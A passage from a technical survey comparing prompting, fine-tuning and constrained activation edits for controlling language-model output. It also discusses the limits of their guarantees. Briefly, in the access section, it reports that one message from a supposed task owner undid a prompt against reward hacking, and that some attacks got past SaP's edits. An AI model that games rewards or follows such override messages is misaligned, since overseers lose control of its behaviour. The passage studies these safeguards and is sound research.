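*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides that kind of evidence for many methods. It tests whether each method can make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include a chosen concept in their answers. A judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

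Prompting performed best overall and fine-tuning second best, while most activation edits did far worse. The main exception was LoReFT, which roughly matched prompting on the smaller model but fell behind on the larger one. Differences of means were among the best ways to detect a concept but were much less effective at steering towards it, another case in which an attribute was easier to read from activations than to change.

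AxBench did not test LiSeCo, RADIANT or SaP. LoReFT's edits solve a constrained problem, but neither the user nor a probe sets the limit. The low scores of fixed vectors are a warning for constrained edits, which often use similar directions. But AxBench did not test limits computed for each activation, so its scores do not show how much they would help. Prompting also has an advantage in this test because it is easy to name a concept in a prompt, while exactly how toxic a text may be could be harder for a user to describe.

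LiSeCo has not been tested for general ability either. Cheng and Amo Alonso measured fluency by perplexity and left benchmark performance to future work, citing Macocco and colleagues (2026), *On the effectiveness-fluency trade-off in LLM conditioning*.

### Data, cost and access

Prompting usually needs the least data. Self Reminder uses no examples, and the truthfulness prompt uses 50. Linear probes do not need many more examples, since LiSeCo's toxicity probes remained accurate with 250 labelled texts. RADIANT drew its training examples from 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs. SaP's training data may be the hardest to obtain, because it includes activations recorded during successful attacks.

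Preparing an edit takes a modest amount of compute. Training LiSeCo's probes takes two minutes per layer, or about an hour for a 32-layer model, and recording the activations took a few hours for each model and dataset. Finding good settings can take much more compute. Michaelov and colleagues used about 7,000 GPU hours for their experiments as a whole, so a method that works with one setting across several models is attractive.

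RADIANT slows generation by about 3 to 7%, depending on the model, and LiSeCo slows it by 8 to 17%. Neither paper gives comparable timings for its prompts. A 50-example prompt gives the model more text to process, but a system can store the results and reuse them for later questions, so the added time depends on how the system runs the model.

The choice of method is often limited by the user's access to the model. Prompting works with any model that accepts text, including those available only through an online service. Activation edits require control over the computation between layers, and fine-tuning also requires gradients, which take a lot of memory. A user without this access can use activation edits or fine-tuning only if the provider offers them.

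None of these studies measures reversibility, but it largely follows from how the methods work. A user can delete a prompt at any time, or switch off an activation edit or the vectors that LoFiT and LoReFT learn. Full fine-tuning overwrites the weights, so undoing it requires a copy of the original model. However, text written under a prompt or an edit stays in the conversation and can still influence the model after the user removes the prompt or edit.

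The ease of undoing a prompt can also be a weakness. In the reward hacking experiments, one sentence from a supposed task owner reversed most of the effect of a prompt against cheating. Someone who can only send messages to a model cannot switch off an activation edit, but may still find a message that works despite it, as some attacks on SaP did.

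## What the constraint guarantees and what it does not

A constrained edit guarantees something about an activation, but users care about the finished text. Five conditions connect the two:

1. The edited activation satisfies the constraint.
2. The probe's score tracks the attribute, even on edited activations.
3. Later layers preserve the effect of the edit.
4. A condition on each token implies a property of the whole text.
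5. The attribute scorer agrees with what people mean by the attribute.

Algebra settles the first condition when a method solves its problem exactly. Only experiments can settle the others.

### How exactly the methods meet their constraints

The half-space projection moves an activation that breaks the limit exactly onto the boundary, and this guarantee would hold even if $w$ were a random direction. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for training probes, confirms that this step works in practice. It sets the size of each edit so that the probe's probability reaches 0.9999 or 0.0001, and hits these targets almost every time. The researchers still had a judge model rate the texts, because hitting the probe's target does not guarantee good text.

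Other methods offer different kinds of guarantee:

| Guarantee | Methods | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact for each activation | LiSeCo, capping, BRACS, the reasoning polytope, COAST, LoReFT | Each edited activation meets the constraint |
| Exact for a fitted distribution | LEACE, mean matching, MiMiC | Group means match, and for MiMiC covariances too |
| Probabilistic under a Gaussian assumption | RADIANT | The probe accepts at least a chosen share of edited activations |
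| None beyond the optimiser's progress | SaP, PPLM, K-Steering | The score usually improves but may miss any given limit |

The in-distribution steering of Vogels and colleagues belongs in the top row only when some steering strength brings the activation within the distance limit. The guarantees for fitted distributions hold exactly only on the data used for fitting, and the means of new texts will differ at least slightly. RADIANT's nominal probability works as a strength setting in practice. SaP stops after 100 gradient steps whether or not the activation has reached the polytope. A-LQR fits none of the rows because its error bound relies on curvature estimated from samples.

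Meeting a constraint more exactly does not always improve the result. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) changed 147 features linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They copied the features' values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, so that the model would prefer "is" to "are". An edit that matched every requested value to within 0.001 reproduced 80% of the natural difference in preference between the two sentences. A simpler edit that matched the values much less closely reproduced 95%. The two edits changed the activation differently, and later layers take the activation as input, not the feature values computed from it.

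### LiSeCo's condition for control of the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition under which control of the activation would carry over to the text. Let $a$ be the attribute scorer. Lemma C.1 of their paper assumes that the probe at layer $l$ satisfies

$$p_l(x) = a\big(f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_{l+1}(x)\big) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathbb{R}^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. In words, the probe equals the scorer applied to the rest of the model, at every possible activation. Keeping the probe's score in a range then keeps the scorer's rating in the same range, because the two are the same function.

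The formula leaves out the step from activation to text. A scorer rates a text, but the model chooses only one token from the last layer's activation. The right-hand side therefore has to include choosing that token and writing the rest of the text, which also depends on the tokens before it. The probe always gives the same activation the same score, even though that activation can lead to different texts after different prompts.

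We can't expect any linear probe to meet the condition, even for a single prompt. If the model always picks the most likely token, a tiny edit usually leaves the text unchanged, so the scorer's rating stays constant until a token changes and then jumps, while the probe's score changes with every movement along $w$. Averaging the ratings over many randomly sampled texts smooths out the jumps, but models such as Llama and Gemma also rescale the last activation to a standard length before they choose a token. Doubling that activation therefore barely changes the token probabilities but doubles $w^\top x$.

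Cheng and Amo Alonso concede that the assumptions are strong and rarely hold in practice. The probe would have to be right at every activation the model can reach, and it would have to be learned perfectly in training. They leave the search for more realistic conditions to future work. They nevertheless write in their introduction that the closed-form solution ensures outputs fall within the target range, which is true of activations but not of text.

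Equality is more than the guarantee needs. Write $a_l(x)$ for the right-hand side of the lemma's equation, and suppose the probe is never wrong by more than $\eta$ on any activation that occurs after editing:

$$|p_l(x) - a_l(x)| \le \eta.$$

If the probe's score on edited activations always falls within $\eta$ of the scorer's rating, keeping the score below $\alpha - \eta$ keeps the rating below $\alpha$. For example, if the error never exceeds 0.03, a probe limit of 0.07 ensures a rating of at most 0.1. If the error can reach 0.1, no positive probe limit can ensure that rating. $\eta$ can't be determined from held-out accuracy, which measures how often the probe is right on ordinary text rather than its largest error on edited activations. None of the methods covered here comes with a bound on that error.

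### Certified margins

A projected activation sits exactly on the boundary, so a small disturbance can push it across. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a controller that keeps a minimum distance from the boundary. They treat the model's depth as continuous time, edit only the first token, and limit a toxicity score computed from the last token. Each edit is again a half-space projection, but it constrains how the score changes over this time. They prove that the distance never falls below a chosen level, or below its initial value if that was smaller.

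The proof requires a smooth toxicity classifier. If the real classifier is not smooth, the controller can use a smooth approximation and add the largest approximation error to the margin, by the same reasoning as for $\eta$ above. The idealised model leaves out separate layers, finite precision, causal masking (which stops tokens from attending to later ones) and random sampling. Singh and colleagues state that the guarantees apply to this model and its score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model. Their experiments are simulations on a small transformer.

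*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a similar idea with learned safety classifiers. Its constraint limits how fast an activation can approach the edge of the safe region, and the limit shrinks as the activation gets closer. Under this constraint, a standard theorem guarantees that a trajectory that starts inside the region stays there. However, the theorem applies to continuous movement, and generation moves in discrete steps from one token to the next. Any such guarantee can also be wrong where the classifiers misjudge which activations are safe.

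### Directions that predict and directions that control

A probe learns which activations accompany an attribute in its training data, but an edit works only if changing the activation changes the text. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal in every training text, and toxicity depends only on the first. Probes with $w = (1,0)$ and $w = (0,1)$ then make identical predictions on those texts. With a limit of 1, the first probe moves an activation at $(3,3)$ to $(1,3)$ and makes the text less toxic. The second moves it to $(3,1)$, which also satisfies its constraint but leaves the toxicity unchanged.

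In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, mention topics such as chess or coffee. Directions taken from each model's output matrix worked better than probe directions, probably because the probes had learned spurious correlations.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that a direction that separates a model's behaviors well can steer it poorly. The researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to change which of two conflicting instructions it followed, such as a request for JSON and a request for plain text. The direction that best separated the two cases had a success rate of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probe directions achieved 0.530. Setting the component along this average to a target value, as a constraint does, achieved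 0.522, so the choice of direction mattered far more than the form of the edit.

Some attributes barely respond to edits at all:

- *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a probe direction to try to change how errors in a model's written reasoning carry through. In one category, none of 726 outputs changed type at any strength. Overall, the probe direction did no better than random ones.
- *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used a probe to predict whether an answer was correct, but fixed linear edits did not correct the wrong answers. The same code did change refusals, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

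When an attribute can be read but not changed, a system can still use the probe to withhold an answer.

Another remedy is to train a different probe. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) first identifies the directions where changes most affect later computation, then restricts the probe to them. Median probe accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially, especially in early and middle layers. A half-space constraint could use such a probe with the same projection formula.

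Che and Li's experiments also show that editing along a direction may change a model's behavior one way and not the other. They computed the direction as the difference between a model's average activations on questions about unfamiliar and familiar films, songs, cities and basketball players. They set an activation's component along this direction to the value from a matched question, using the same minimum-norm edit that Ogasawara and colleagues use for a single trait. Without edits, the model declined to answer the two kinds of question at different rates, and the table shows how much of that difference each edit reproduced or removed.

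| Model | Raising the component (familiar names) | Lowering the component (unfamiliar names) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, a floor on this component would make the model decline more often, but a ceiling would hardly make it decline less. In Gemma, the ceiling would have a larger effect than the floor. The effect of one therefore can't be inferred from a test of the other. Later layers may also compensate for the change, and these edits covered only one layer and one token.

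*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that successful steering shows only that moving activations along a direction can control behaviour, not that the model uses that direction to represent the concept. This may not matter to a user who just wants less toxic text, but it is harder to predict when an edit will stop working without knowing why it works.

### Activations outside the normal range

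Strong edits can work for reasons that have little to do with the model's usual computation. Che and Li tested a published feature that tends to be active when Gemma 2 2B reads an unfamiliar name. Raising it to a high but natural value increased the share of questions the model declined by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. With the same layer, token and prompts, raising it beyond any value seen in unedited runs had a clear effect, an increase of 12 points. Very strict limits, such as a probe probability of $10^{-8}$, may likewise work by pushing activations to values on which nobody has tested the probe.

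*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that adding a fixed steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. The possible prompts can be listed, even if the list is endless, but activation space is continuous, so nearly every point in it matches no prompt. Even if someone chose a vector that made one token's activation match another prompt's, the next token's activation would almost surely differ.

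Their proof does not cover projection, but a short argument does. Every projected activation has a probe score of exactly $b$, the limit. Prompts can produce only countably many scores, so for almost every choice of $b$, no unedited activation has that score, and no projected activation can match an unedited one.

An edited activation that doesn't exactly match any natural activation can still be very close to one, so the distance matters more than whether there is an exact match. At the first place where a method edits, the activation before the edit is natural, so the edited activation is no further from the nearest natural one than the length of the edit. Minimising that length is a sensible precaution, but the probe may still be inaccurate at the edited activation.

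This also limits what a well-calibrated probe guarantees. Calibration means that among ordinary texts with a score of 0.1, about one in ten is toxic. That rate may not hold after an edit forces the score to 0.1, because the edit may change the score without changing what made the text toxic. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports good calibration on 600 held-out comments for a probe trained on only 64 sentences. However, its method uses the probe's output only to scale the strength of the edit, so the output only has to rank tokens correctly, whereas a hard limit on a probability requires the value itself to be accurate.

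Probes may also fail on new kinds of text. LiSeCo's language probes failed to transfer to computer code in Gemma but transferred well in the other two models. A change in sampling can also lower a probe's score. The probe for correct answers in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* scored 0.716 on held-out data and 0.610 on the final test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute most of this drop to temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

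### Later layers and later tokens

An edit's effect on the text depends on how the remaining layers process it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly concepts at each layer connect to the model's output. Some concepts were present but not aligned with the output, and steering them had no effect until late layers, such as layer 22 in Gemma. LiSeCo's last-layer edit satisfied the probe but produced Spanish less than half the time, which suggests that even a late layer does not ensure this alignment.

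An edit can also have too little effect if it changes activations at too few layers and tokens. When Che and Li set the component along a refusal direction to zero at one layer and token, refusals fell by 5 percentage points. Doing the same at every layer and token reduced them by 45 points.

The guarantee then has to extend from single tokens to the whole text. LiSeCo trains its probes on the last token of complete texts, but during generation it applies them to every new token of an unfinished one. This is clearly a problem for truthfulness, because one later word can make a sentence false.

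Small risks also add up. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of making the text unacceptable, the risk for 100 tokens would be

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%,$$

and for 1,000 tokens it would be 63%. Real tokens are not independent, but even without that assumption the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each token. A guarantee of 99% for a 100-token text would follow from a risk of at most 0.01% per token.

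The model can also counteract the edit. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that correct themselves partway through a steered text. This happens at intermediate strengths, since weak edits hardly affect the answer and very strong ones make it incoherent. Self-correction helps if the edit pushed the model off topic, but it could also undo an edit meant to make the text safer.

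### What the scorer measures

Even perfect control of the scorer's rating would not guarantee that readers agree with that rating. In the LiSeCo experiments on toxicity and sentiment, the classifiers that scored the finished texts had also labelled the probes' training texts. This is a fair way to test whether controlling the probe's output also controls the scorer's rating, but any mistake in the classifier can affect both the constraint and the evaluation. The toxicity classifier was also trained on the collection of online comments that supplied the probe's training texts and the test prompts.

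A scorer can also count broken text as a success. In one setting of *How Language Models Choose Sides*, an automatic check recorded a success rate of 0.276, although 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. A separate fluency check catches this kind of failure. Other unintended changes are easier to miss, and Goyal and Daumé (2026) point out that few evaluations test whether an edit changes only the intended property.

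Human ratings can at least help measure how far to trust a scorer. Che and Li had two people label 574 responses and compared their labels with the judge model's. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on responses that declined to answer and its accuracy on the rest, was 94%.

### A statistical guarantee about text

Instead of following every step from activation to text, one can test the finished text directly. Suppose a team fixes all the settings, generates 300 independent outputs and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were $q$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-q)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

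$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%,$$

so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. For larger tests with no violations, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs. Bounding the rate at 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean outputs. A single violation in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for prompts that defeat the edit. Several continuations of the same prompt don't count as independent tests of new prompts. If the scorer detects only 80% of the texts that people would call violations, a 1% bound on detected violations becomes a 1.25% bound on actual violations.

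Using the test data to choose the settings also invalidates the calculation. A single setting with a true violation rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of producing 300 outputs without a violation. If a team tries 20 such settings on separate samples of 300, the chance that at least one produces no violations is about 63%. *How Far Can You Steer?* similarly concludes that researchers must finalize an edit before evaluating it.

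Most published tests are too small to give strong bounds on the failure rate. LiSeCo's toxicity test included only 80 to 93 prompts per model that would otherwise have led to toxic text. Even a perfect result on 80 prompts would give an upper bound of 3.7%, and only for prompts selected in the same way. Such a bound does not depend on the KKT conditions, so it would apply equally to a prompt or a fine-tuned model.

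### Conformal calibration

Conformal methods use similar test data to choose a threshold. *CORA* (2026) applies one to agents that operate a phone. A risk score decides whether the agent may carry out an action. For a threshold $\tau$, let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if the system would allow a harmful action in calibration example $i$, and 0 otherwise. CORA chooses the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\tau) + 1\Big) \le \alpha.$$

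With 300 examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, this allows at most two harmful actions in the calibration data. The average rate of harmful actions on new data is then at most 1% if the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This guarantee holds on average over repeated calibrations, so it is weaker than 95% confidence in one particular threshold.

This is harder to apply to an activation edit, because the method requires that loosening the threshold never remove a violation in any example. CORA meets this requirement because its threshold only allows or blocks an action the agent has already proposed. Changing a probe limit can produce an entirely different text, as when Gemma went from stolen gold bars to a stolen cow, so a looser limit could happen to remove a violation. One solution is to count an example as a violation at a given limit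 if that limit or any stricter one on the list produces a violation, though the chosen limit may then be stricter than necessary. Another is to keep the edit fixed and calibrate a rule for withholding the finished text.

Related work calibrates other kinds of decisions:

- *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) steers robots by changing their instructions. Among cases where steering would do harm, it limits the probability of wrongly allowing it.
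- *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) intervenes in the choice of tokens and limits how often it does so unnecessarily.

No published method seems to apply conformal calibration to the activation edit itself. MERA, the half-space method that Vogels and colleagues used as a baseline, comes closest to combining minimum-norm edits with a guarantee about performance. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to reduce a model's errors. MERA calibrates when to edit and by how much, and makes no edit if it finds no correction that it can apply with confidence. According to Hedström and colleagues, this provably improves performance whenever MERA makes an edit. Such a guarantee about average errors would still not limit the toxicity of each text.
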